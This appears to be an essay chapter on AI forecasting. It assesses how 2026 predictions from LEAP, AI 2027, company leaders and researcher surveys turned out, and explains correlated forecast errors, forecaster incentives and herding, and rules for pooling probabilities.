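### Forecasts for 2026

The answer to one LEAP question about 2026 already looks fairly clear. When the panel's spring wave opened on 20 April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

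The panel forecast slower growth than the recent trend. Its forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days implies one doubling every 216 days. That is close to the seven months METR first published for the period since 2019, but much slower than the 131 days in its revised fit since 2023. METR's rates are for the 50% horizon, so the comparison is approximate. Extending the faster rate from the day the survey opened would have given a forecast of about 5.8 hours.

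Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and sits on the panel, forecast six. In October, he compared his own forecasts with those of experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders over the previous 18 months. The superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. Experts did somewhat better but also underestimated it, and only the company leaders mostly overestimated it.

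His own forecasts were usually higher than the panel's but often still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% at the end of 2025.

Revenue again exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median for leading companies, $225 billion, is the only forecast he thinks may turn out too high.

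Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That was a reasonable hedge, even though the fast trend continued. The second reason was a mistake in how he interpreted low scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a two-point gain at low scores can indicate very fast progress.

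The finding that nearly everyone was too cautious suits Todd's March 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he and the other panellists had registered many of these forecasts in advance, so he couldn't adjust those afterwards.

### How *AI 2027* is doing

The scenario *AI 2027* contains dated predictions for revenue, computing power, benchmarks and politics. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, grades it by estimating how fast each quantity is moving relative to the predictions, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

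These percentages depend on how the items are combined. The first grading averaged by category, to keep the 7 predictions about computing power from dominating the 15. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. One of the slowest items was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The August grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and some old ones on computing power. Dropping expired items makes sense when measuring the current pace, but part of the rise from 65% may come from the shorter list.

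Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. The scenario was less accurate about how people and governments would react. The biggest numerical error was overestimating public concern about AI, a mistake the AI Digest respondents also made. The scenario had China's government merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues see no sign of this. It also gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the actual lead at the end of 2025 was zero to two months.

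A pace of 75% would still be one of the better results in this record. It is also roughly what the authors should have expected, because the scenario followed the path they thought most likely, and their median dates were later than the scenario's.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* used trends to forecast AGI by 2027. A 2026 scorecard with the same main title grades three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

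### The mathematics forecast

AI researchers' worst miss so far is in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026. That same month, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

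A median of 2054 leaves room for earlier dates, so this isn't automatically an error. The size of the surprise depends on how much probability the researchers gave to the first two years. If someone thinks the event is equally likely in every year until it happens, and has a median 29.5 years away, her chance of seeing it within 21 months is

$$1 - 0.5^{\,1.75/29.5} \approx 4\%.$$

Most people's curves start lower than that, because they expect AI to improve. Todd had given the event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

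Researchers had done better before. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, asked about 32 milestones, including folding laundry, writing high-school essays and playing the video game Angry Birds. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the timing of the forecasts as a whole "just right", although AI had still not reached the laundry and Angry Birds milestones. One good result and one bad one from the same series of surveys suggest that researchers' accuracy depends a lot on which years the forecasts cover.

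### What company leaders said would happen

Todd thinks that things company leaders said would happen in six months generally happened in six to 18 months. An outsider who had allowed for that delay would have made pretty good forecasts.

Others have graded the leaders more harshly. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions, one as a hit and four as misses. Three of the misses came from heads of AI companies. Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

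These two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because a prediction that comes true late counts as wrong in the ledger, while Todd asks how late it was. By August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using about three workdays of agents' effort for each workday of their own. If that counts as agents joining the workforce, Altman's prediction was off by less than a year. Musk's prediction is harder to defend. Eleven months after his deadline, AI had solved problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, but METR still found it worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For planning, the length of the delay is more useful than the number of misses, as long as the predicted events do eventually happen.

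The ledger's fourth miss is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The grade is based on the number of radiologists in the US, which rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That increase shows that the advice was bad, but it can't show whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do, which is what Hinton predicted.

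Only a few company targets came due in 2026. OpenAI met its target of an automated research intern only if you accept the company's own definition of one. Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" is still open, but in November Anthropic judged that its newest release didn't meet its threshold for automating AI research. Powerful AI, meaning a system smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, would presumably meet that threshold, so late 2026 will probably pass without it unless Anthropic has a much better unreleased system.

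Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. This partly supports the view that adoption is slow, though revenue has grown faster than even the bullish forecasters expected. Forecasters also slightly underestimated AI use at work. Most of the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

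### How much so short a record can show

Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes a surprising number of questions. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another says 60%. The first has the better expected Brier score, but only by (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 per question. On any single question she is either 0.07 ahead or 0.13 behind, a standard deviation of about 0.092. For her average lead to be two standard errors above zero, they need about

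$$\left(\frac{2 \times 0.092}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 340$$

independent questions. The 2022 tournament had 38. Its finding that experts and superforecasters were equally accurate rules out a large difference, but a useful one could easily have gone undetected.

The four AI results were also not independent, because they had much the same cause: language models improved faster than people expected. Experts gave the Olympiad outcome 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the ratios for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. Multiplying the ratios, as if these were four separate tests, gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. Treating them as a single test gives odds closer to 3 to 1, and the truth is probably nearer that lower number. The same applies to Todd's comparison, because fast progress in AI raises benchmark scores, time horizons and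 revenue together.

A track record also depends on which forecasts are graded. The ledger covers the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be extreme. Its single hit, an Olympiad gold by 2025, comes from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and a person can sensibly take a bet at good odds while thinking he will probably lose. The annual State of AI Report avoids selecting predictions afterwards by publishing about ten a year and grading all of them. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. But a hit rate of 48% means little without probabilities, since a forecaster can raise it by making safer predictions.

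Even questions chosen in advance can fail to resolve clearly. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) could use only the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

The biggest weakness is that nearly all these results come from a few years in which AI progress was fast. In such a period, a person who answers "sooner" to every question will look skilled even if she knows nothing. Separating knowledge from a general lean towards early dates would also require results from a slow period, and there has been little slow progress since 2022. The closest thing to a test is SWE-bench Verified in 2025, where progress was slower than both the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* had predicted.

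Some forecasts can be shown to be overconfident before the results are in. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. One question was about the share of contestants that the best AI would beat in a major programming contest. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, found that at most half of the ranges could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. People had given narrow ranges in different places, although anyone could have written "0 to 100". He saw the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected fast progress and among those who didn't. The record therefore gives reasons to make many forecasts wider as well as earlier.

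### From one year to twenty-five

Short-range results are of limited help in deciding whose AGI date to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

The AI Digest survey gave a similar result for timelines. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This makes sense because much of the disagreement over AGI dates is about what benchmark scores mean, and one year of scores can't settle that.

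The general evidence on forecasting skill doesn't reach far enough ahead either. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. LEAP's median AGI date is about 24 years away, nearly 30 times as far. Todd's rule for company leaders has the same limit. A six-month claim can take 18 months, but we can't infer from that whether a three-year claim will take nine years. Sarma and colleagues say that extending such methods to long-range questions is an open problem. They recommend tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, partly to find out which early results predict later ones.

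AI forecasters may eventually help. In September 2026 an AI won the quarterly Metaculus Cup for the first time. Developers can limit such a system, unlike a person, to the information available at some past date and test it on questions whose answers are already known. In principle that could quickly produce hundreds of scored long-range forecasts. But the underlying model may have learned the answers in training, and a model trained only on data up to 2016 would be a much weaker forecaster.

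In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s. They found that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and that then-current predictions resembled ones that had already failed. More than a third placed the event 15 to 25 years after the prediction. This is a good reason to distrust dates based on intuition alone, but those forecasters had no time horizons or benchmark trends to work from, so their failures are weaker evidence against forecasts that use them.

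The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would be very weak evidence about which group's forecasts for 2050 to believe.

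## When sources agree because they share evidence or incentives

The record is too short to show whose AGI date deserves trust, so one alternative is to look for agreement between sources. If company leaders, surveys and trend models all point towards earlier dates, that conclusion seems safer than if only one of them did. Social scientists call this triangulation. In an encyclopedia entry on the term, Alan Bryman writes that it most often means combining two or more research methods to see whether their results converge. He also records the criticism that triangulation is naively realist, because it seems to assume there is one fact for all the methods to find. This is a practical worry with AGI, since a survey and a model can give the same date while forecasting different things.

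*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) argues that agreement between approaches is informative only if their main sources of bias are unrelated. A randomised trial and a comparison of siblings can both mislead, but probably for different reasons, so if they agree, the most likely explanation is that they are right. Agreement is most convincing when the biases would push the results in opposite directions.

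*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* gives a more cautious definition, in which researchers assume only that the biases are "largely unrelated". They are also supposed to choose their approaches in advance so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Analysts forecasting AI progress instead collect whatever forecasts exist and have to work out afterwards how independent they are.

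### What a second source adds

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She then reads two reports, each three times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, she triples the odds twice and gets 9 to 4, or 69%. If the second report just repeats the first, she should triple them only once, which gives 3 to 4, or 43%.

Forecasts can be correlated, but their errors have to be independent. Two thermometers in a garden agree because they both respond to the temperature, which is no reason to distrust them. But if they hang in the same patch of sun, they will both read too high, so the second can't correct the first.

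The same idea gives a formula for how many independent sources a group is worth. Suppose $n$ forecasters all make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With $n_{\text{eff}}$ fully independent forecasters, it would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

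$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation between errors | 3 sources are worth | 10 sources are worth | 100 sources are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Ten sources whose errors correlate at 0.5 are about as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more sources can never raise that number above two. Even at a correlation of 0.2, the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey would be only as informative as 5.0 independent forecasters, and 30 of them would be as informative as 4.4.

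Nobody knows how correlated the errors in AGI date forecasts are, because there are no errors to measure yet. Results from short-range forecasts suggest the correlation isn't small. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters gave each of the four AI results described earlier less than even odds, and all four happened.

Averaging never removes a bias that every source shares. Suppose each forecaster's date is five years too early, plus or minus an independent error of about ten years. One forecaster's typical (root-mean-square) error is then $\sqrt{5^2 + 10^2} \approx 11$ years. For the average of 100 forecasters it is $\sqrt{5^2 + 1^2} \approx 5.1$ years, and adding more forecasters can't bring it below five. Anyone who looked only at the scatter among the forecasts would think the average was accurate to within a year or so.

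A plain average also gives too much weight to evidence that all the forecasters share (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012, *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*). Suppose ten forecasters have read the same public evidence, and it is four times as informative as the private evidence each of them has. Each rightly gives the public evidence a weight of 80%, so it also has a weight of 80% in their average. But someone who could see all ten pieces of private evidence would give the public evidence only 4 parts in 14, or 29%, and the private evidence the other 10. Some formulas for combining forecasts try to correct for this.

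### Shared evidence in AI forecasting

METR's time-horizon chart is probably the most widely shared public evidence. One version of the AI Futures Model is anchored to it, LEAP asked its panel a question based on it, and Sarma and colleagues include it among the trends they review. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative of real work, that problem affects all three.

Company announcements can move many forecasters at once, as OpenAI's announcement of o3's FrontierMath score did during the AI Digest survey. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't learn this until the day of the announcement. The shared evidence made the forecasts better in this case, but if the o3 score had been misleading, hundreds of forecasts would have been wrong together.

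Some of the same people are also involved in several of these sources. Ajeya Cotra, who built the best-known early model based on computing power, now works at METR. Benjamin Todd sits on the LEAP panel and wrote the 80,000 Hours review that Sarma and colleagues cite as evidence that forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo for feedback on their report, which discusses forecasts by both. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, who expects slow adoption. Asking people to check a draft that discusses their work is good practice, but it makes the review less independent of them.

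Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of that report's text under human direction. The researchers saw no sign that the models' mistakes were biased in one direction, but they watched for blind spots the models might share. As more analysts work this way, the models could become another source of shared error.

Several methods in the AI Futures Project's November update depend on similar evidence. Lifland and colleagues present five simple approaches alongside their main model. One extends Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI has automated, and another extends people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. The main model keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate for Anthropic. Although a mistake in one formula wouldn't affect the others, a mistake about what was happening inside Anthropic in 2026 would affect several of the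 results.

### Three methods that moved the same way

Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier AGI dates. They argue that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal". By their figures, the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and newer data moves the median of Cotra's model to around 2030. They rate the shift's robustness as "high", a rating meant to cover both consistency and independence.

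Other parts of the report make the word "independent" hard to accept. The report warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors, and that company forecasts and spending reinforce each other. It also cites an "independent European policy assessment" as further support for AGI between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. By its own description, that assessment reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published both.

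Still, METR's time-horizon chart can't explain the whole shift, because AI Impacts collected its 2023 and 2024 answers before METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. The likelier common cause is ChatGPT and the systems that followed it, which everyone could see. Responding to real progress is not an error, but people may have misjudged, in the same direction, how much evidence a good chatbot provides about AGI.

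The models based on computing power are less prone to that mistake, because their forecast dates change when training runs get larger or more efficient, regardless of how impressive people find the results. So the three methods together provide more evidence than one source would, but less than three independent sources would.

The forecasters also agree much less than they seem to. All of them now give earlier dates than they did in 2020, but those dates are still decades apart. LEAP's experts give 2050, and the AI Futures Project gives 2027. If the forecasters were merely copying each other, their dates would be closer together.

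The claim that AI is quickly getting better at long tasks comes closer to meeting the epidemiologists' condition. METR scores most of its tasks automatically, Mertens and colleagues asked experienced workers to judge AI's output, and OpenAI measured its agents' success in its own research. Any of these measurements could be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Predicting a date for AGI from that claim requires further assumptions, which none of the three tested.

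### What each group stands to gain

Shared incentives can correlate errors even when people have different evidence. Every group that forecasts AI has something to gain from particular answers, though rarely from one answer only:

| Group | Reasons to favour early dates | Reasons to favour late dates or caution |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Capital, customers, recruits and government support | Stricter regulation, public alarm, and legal liability for statements that mislead investors |
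| Academic researchers | Grants and students for a fashionable field | Standing among colleagues who remember past hype; attachment to methods that companies neglect |
| AI safety organisations | Urgency, attention and donations | Loss of credibility when an early date passes |
| Professional bodies | Influence and public funding for the field | Protection of members' jobs and of their varied research |
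| Forecasters and commentators | Attention for a bold prediction that AGI is near | Safety in staying near the consensus, or attention for bold scepticism |

Regulation gives companies mixed motives. A chief executive who says powerful AI is two years away may bring on stricter rules, but also gets invited to help write them. Legal liability pushes companies towards vague forecasts more than towards early or late ones. A lawyer will prefer "could arrive as early as" to "will arrive by", which may be one reason so many company forecasts are hard to score.

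Academics who doubt current methods often have an alternative of their own. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and can't plan. He has proposed a different architecture, which Sarma and colleagues describe. If he is right, his research programme becomes much more important. But he may equally have chosen it because he had already concluded that language models would fall short.

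For safety organisations, an early date is also an argument for action. In the same post that moved their forecast to 2027, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. METR is in a more awkward position because it can't assess much without AI companies' cooperation, though it takes no payment from them for its assessments.

A professional body has to publish something its members can accept. When most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, they also implied that the field needs a wider range of research, including the kinds many of them do. A medical or legal association has a similar incentive to doubt that machines will soon do its members' work, or to warn that they will if the warning might win its members protection.

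A group's forecasts can be skewed even if everyone in it reports their view honestly. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 is more likely to join an AI company or a safety organisation than someone who expects it in 2080, who may never think the question worth writing about. Published AGI dates will therefore skew early, and asking more people of the same kind won't correct this.

### Herding and standing out

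Economists have studied how incentives distort forecasts of growth and inflation, for which outcomes are known every year. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two theories that predict opposite distortions.

In the first theory, forecasters want to look well informed. Suppose the consensus for next year's growth is 2%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and she trusts the two equally. Her honest forecast is 3%. If she announces it to an audience that knows she averages the two, they will infer that her evidence pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects her evidence to look a point too high. If she announces 2.5% instead, they will infer that her evidence pointed to 3%, which matches the growth she expects. She therefore has a reason to move her forecast towards the consensus, which economists call herding.

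An audience that understands this will stop taking her numbers literally. She can then credibly convey whether her evidence is above or below the consensus, but not by how much, so her forecasts are no longer shaded but become vague.

The second theory treats forecasting as a contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) shows that such a contest can create disagreement among forecasters who share the same beliefs. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If they all say 2%, each has a 50% chance of winning a hundredth of the prize. Anyone who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of winning the whole prize. Forecasters keep switching until 50 say 2%, 25 say 1% and 25 say 3%, at which point nobody can gain by switching.

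Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of American growth from 1976 to 1995 to test whether forecasters' incentives affect how far they stray from the consensus. Independent forecasters, who depend most on publicity, strayed by 0.82 percentage points on average. Economists at industrial corporations, who mostly advise their own managers, strayed by 0.37. The average forecast was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare, partly because forecasters who try to stand out err in different directions, and averaging cancels those errors.

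Most of the evidence from growth forecasts suggests that forecasters try to stand out. Using *Business Week*'s annual survey from 1972 to 2004, Marinovic and colleagues estimate that forecasters gave their own information a weight of 27%, about twice the 13% that would have made their forecasts most accurate. They acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same pattern. The studies of stock analysts they review are more mixed, with some evidence that analysts herd more when they are inexperienced or forecasting further ahead.

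That last finding suggests that herding could be a bigger problem for AGI dates than for next year's growth. Public commentary may instead fit the "Rolodex hypothesis" that Laster and colleagues mention, in which people with extreme views get attention whether or not they turn out to be right, because journalists know whom to call for an optimistic or pessimistic view. A commentator who predicts AGI next year, or never, can get that attention long before anyone can check the forecast. If so, public debate exaggerates how much people disagree, while more cautious forecasts may understate it.

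Neither theory explains why a whole group of forecasters would lean in the same direction. That happens only when forecasters or their employers want a particular answer to be true. Laster and colleagues found almost no sign of such a lean in growth forecasts, but they hadn't sorted firms by how much each would gain from growth. They cite Takatoshi Ito's study of exchange rates, which found that forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Marinovic and colleagues report that more optimistic stock analysts have had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues.

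Political loyalty can have a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) describes research by Benjamin Kay, Aeimit Lakdawala and Jane Ryngaert on economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey. Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters did, and the Republicans' forecasts became less accurate. The researchers found no such bias in forecasts of inflation or unemployment. Like growth, the AGI date is the headline number that people argue about, so forecasts of it may be more prone to this kind of bias than forecasts of, say, a benchmark score.

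### What a motive shows, and how to test for it

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Suppose company leaders would announce that AGI is near 90% of the time if it were, and 60% of the time if it weren't. Their announcement would multiply the odds that AGI is near by 1.5, raising a 20% probability to 27%. If they were equally likely to make the announcement either way, the probability would remain 20%. The announcement would be evidence against early AGI only if leaders were more likely to make it when it was false, and it is hard to see why they would be. A strong motive to make a statement is therefore a reason to give it little weight and look at other evidence.

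Statements against interest are valuable for the same reason. If leaders would admit to a serious delay 25% of the time when AGI was not near, and only 5% of the time when it was, an admission would lower a 20% probability that AGI was near to about 5%. In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later within months of publishing *AI 2027*. That was embarrassing for a group that wants people to act urgently, and it is decent evidence that the group wasn't choosing dates for effect. The test is imperfect because people have several interests at once, and admitting a mistake can also earn trust.

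Comparing private forecasts with public ones is a more direct test. In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) found that participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of about 40 American forecasters, overreacted to their own information and underreacted to news that everyone had, as people would if they wanted to stand out. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which it keeps private for about five years, showed neither pattern. Using a model of these incentives, Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the forecasters' real beliefs differed from one another 20–80% less than their published forecasts did.

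Anonymity alone doesn't make a forecast private in this sense. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is anonymous, but its members tend to submit forecasts they have already prepared for publication.

AI companies' internal plans and data are the closest equivalent to private forecasts. METR's visit to Anthropic partly tested the company's public statements against this kind of evidence, which supported its talk of acceleration. But employees can be too optimistic even when they aren't speaking to investors, and METR gave very little weight to what staff said about their own productivity.

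Tracing each claim back to its original data also helps. Anthropic's submission to the White House and Jack Clark's testimony to Congress gave much the same dates for powerful AI as Dario Amodei's 2024 essay. Unless Anthropic and Clark had new evidence, the three documents contain one forecast rather than three. Sarma and colleagues quote the essay as an example of one school of thought, and elsewhere mention the White House submission alongside the evidence from capital spending.

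Finally, a forecaster can leave out one source at a time and see how much the forecast changes. She has to remove the source's evidence everywhere it appears, because dropping METR from a list of forecasters, for example, does not remove its influence if the forecasting models still use METR's data.

Without METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues would probably be closer to the later dates they gave in August for a superhuman AI researcher. The AI Impacts median would still be 2042. So the case that AGI will come sooner than people expected in 2020 doesn't depend on any one source, but the case for 2027 depends heavily on a single assessment that outsiders can't fully check.

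### Agreement on easy questions

Even forecasters with unrelated errors can agree because the question is easy rather than because they are skilled. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) studied an investment platform on which seven AI advisers, each set up to reason in a different style, forecast asset prices about three months ahead. Across 928 forecasts, mostly of shares, the advisers' average prediction missed the actual return by 15.15 percentage points, compared with 14.99 for a prediction of no change.

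The advisers' forecasts were closer when they agreed, but that wasn't a sign of reliability. They agreed about assets whose prices don't move much, and anyone's forecast would have been closer on those. In the quarter of cases where the advisers agreed most, their average missed by 10.31 points, compared with 21.05 in the quarter where they agreed least. Predicting no change gave almost the same errors, 9.89 and 21.15 points.

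A second apparent benefit of agreement depended on the scoring method. When at least six of the seven advisers agreed on a direction, their average prediction was right about the direction 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. When Ramdowar instead scored the direction that most advisers chose, the 44% rose to 54% and the benefit disappeared.

The study has limits. Ramdowar works for the platform, all seven advisers run on Google's Gemini models, and the results cover only four overlapping periods in 2026. The advisers also tended to predict small changes, so their errors could never differ much from those of a no-change rule. These limits don't weaken the advice to compare a group's forecasts with those of a simple rule before trusting the group's agreement.

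LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave forecasts within half an hour of each other for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. All three groups forecast slower growth than the recent trend, although the obvious rule for forecasting AI progress is to assume that the current trend will continue. Within weeks, METR had published a measurement about as long as the groups expected for December.

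## Formulas for combining probabilities

When sources disagree, anyone who needs a single probability has to combine their estimates. Suppose three sources put the chance that AGI will be on sale by the end of 2030 at 90%, 40% and 2%. The average is 44%, the median is 40%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 33%. Each formula suits some kinds of disagreement, so choosing one requires checking first whether the sources really disagree, and then why.

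### One question, one definition, one date

Combining forecasts only makes sense if they all cover the same event, with the same definition and deadline. The analyst should write these down, then convert each forecast to match.

Converting forecasts to a common date is the easiest step. Scott Alexander's forecasts of 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034 imply about 36% by 2030, assuming the probability rises linearly between those years. If a forecast assumes that AGI arrives this century, the analyst multiplies the forecast probability by the forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive this century.

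Adjusting for different definitions takes more judgement. Suppose the middle source originally gave a 60% chance that AGI will exist inside some company by the end of 2030, with 40% by the end of 2028 and 20% in the two years after. The analyst thinks an AGI from the earlier period has an 80% chance of being on sale by the end of 2030, and one from the later period a 40% chance. The converted forecast is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 40%. Her guesses about the delay lowered the original probability by a third, so she should publish them with the result.

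Some sources don't give a probability to convert. OpenAI gave none for its target of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* says that AI company leaders' claims can't be compared directly with its own questions. The forecaster can leave a target out of the pool and treat it as background evidence, or she can assign it a range of probabilities based on how similar targets have turned out and see how much the answer changes. If the range is 20% to 60%, adding the target to the three sources puts the average between 38% and 48%.

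Qualitative views are usually better left out of the formula. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, but any probability the analyst derived from that would be her own forecast, wrongly attributed to the respondents.

### Three rules for a single probability

A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1,

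$$p_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i.$$

A logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean of the odds:

$$\frac{p_{\log}}{1-p_{\log}} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

The median is the middle value. All the examples in this section give every source equal weight.

The linear pool of the three sources is (0.90 + 0.40 + 0.02)/3 = 44%. For the logarithmic pool, the odds are 9, 0.667 and 0.0204. Their product is 0.122, and its cube root is 0.497, which corresponds to a probability of 33%. The logarithmic pool is lower because 2% is much more extreme in odds (49 to 1 against) than 90% is (9 to 1 in favour). In percentage points, the two are about equally far from 50%, so they nearly cancel out in the linear pool.

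The rules differ most when one source gives a probability close to zero:

| Lowest source gives | Linear pool | Median | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 56% | 40% | 61% |
| 2% | 44% | 40% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 40% | 15% |
| 0% | 43% | 40% | 0% |

If one source lowers its probability from 2% to 0.1%, the linear pool hardly changes, because the difference is only 1.9 percentage points. The logarithmic pool falls by more than half, because the source's odds fall by a factor of 20. That large drop is appropriate if the source has decisive evidence, such as a law that bans the product until 2032, but not if the source is guessing, because one guess then overrules everyone else.

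A single answer of exactly zero forces the logarithmic pool to zero. This is a problem with surveys, where people often enter 0 to mean "very unlikely". In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer for full automation of labour within ten years was 0%. An analyst can replace the zeros with some small number, but the result then depends heavily on that number.

The median has the opposite weakness. If the middle of three sources gives 40%, the median is 40% whether the lowest gives 39% or 0%. This protects a survey of thousands against typing errors and wild answers, but with three sources it discards most of the information.

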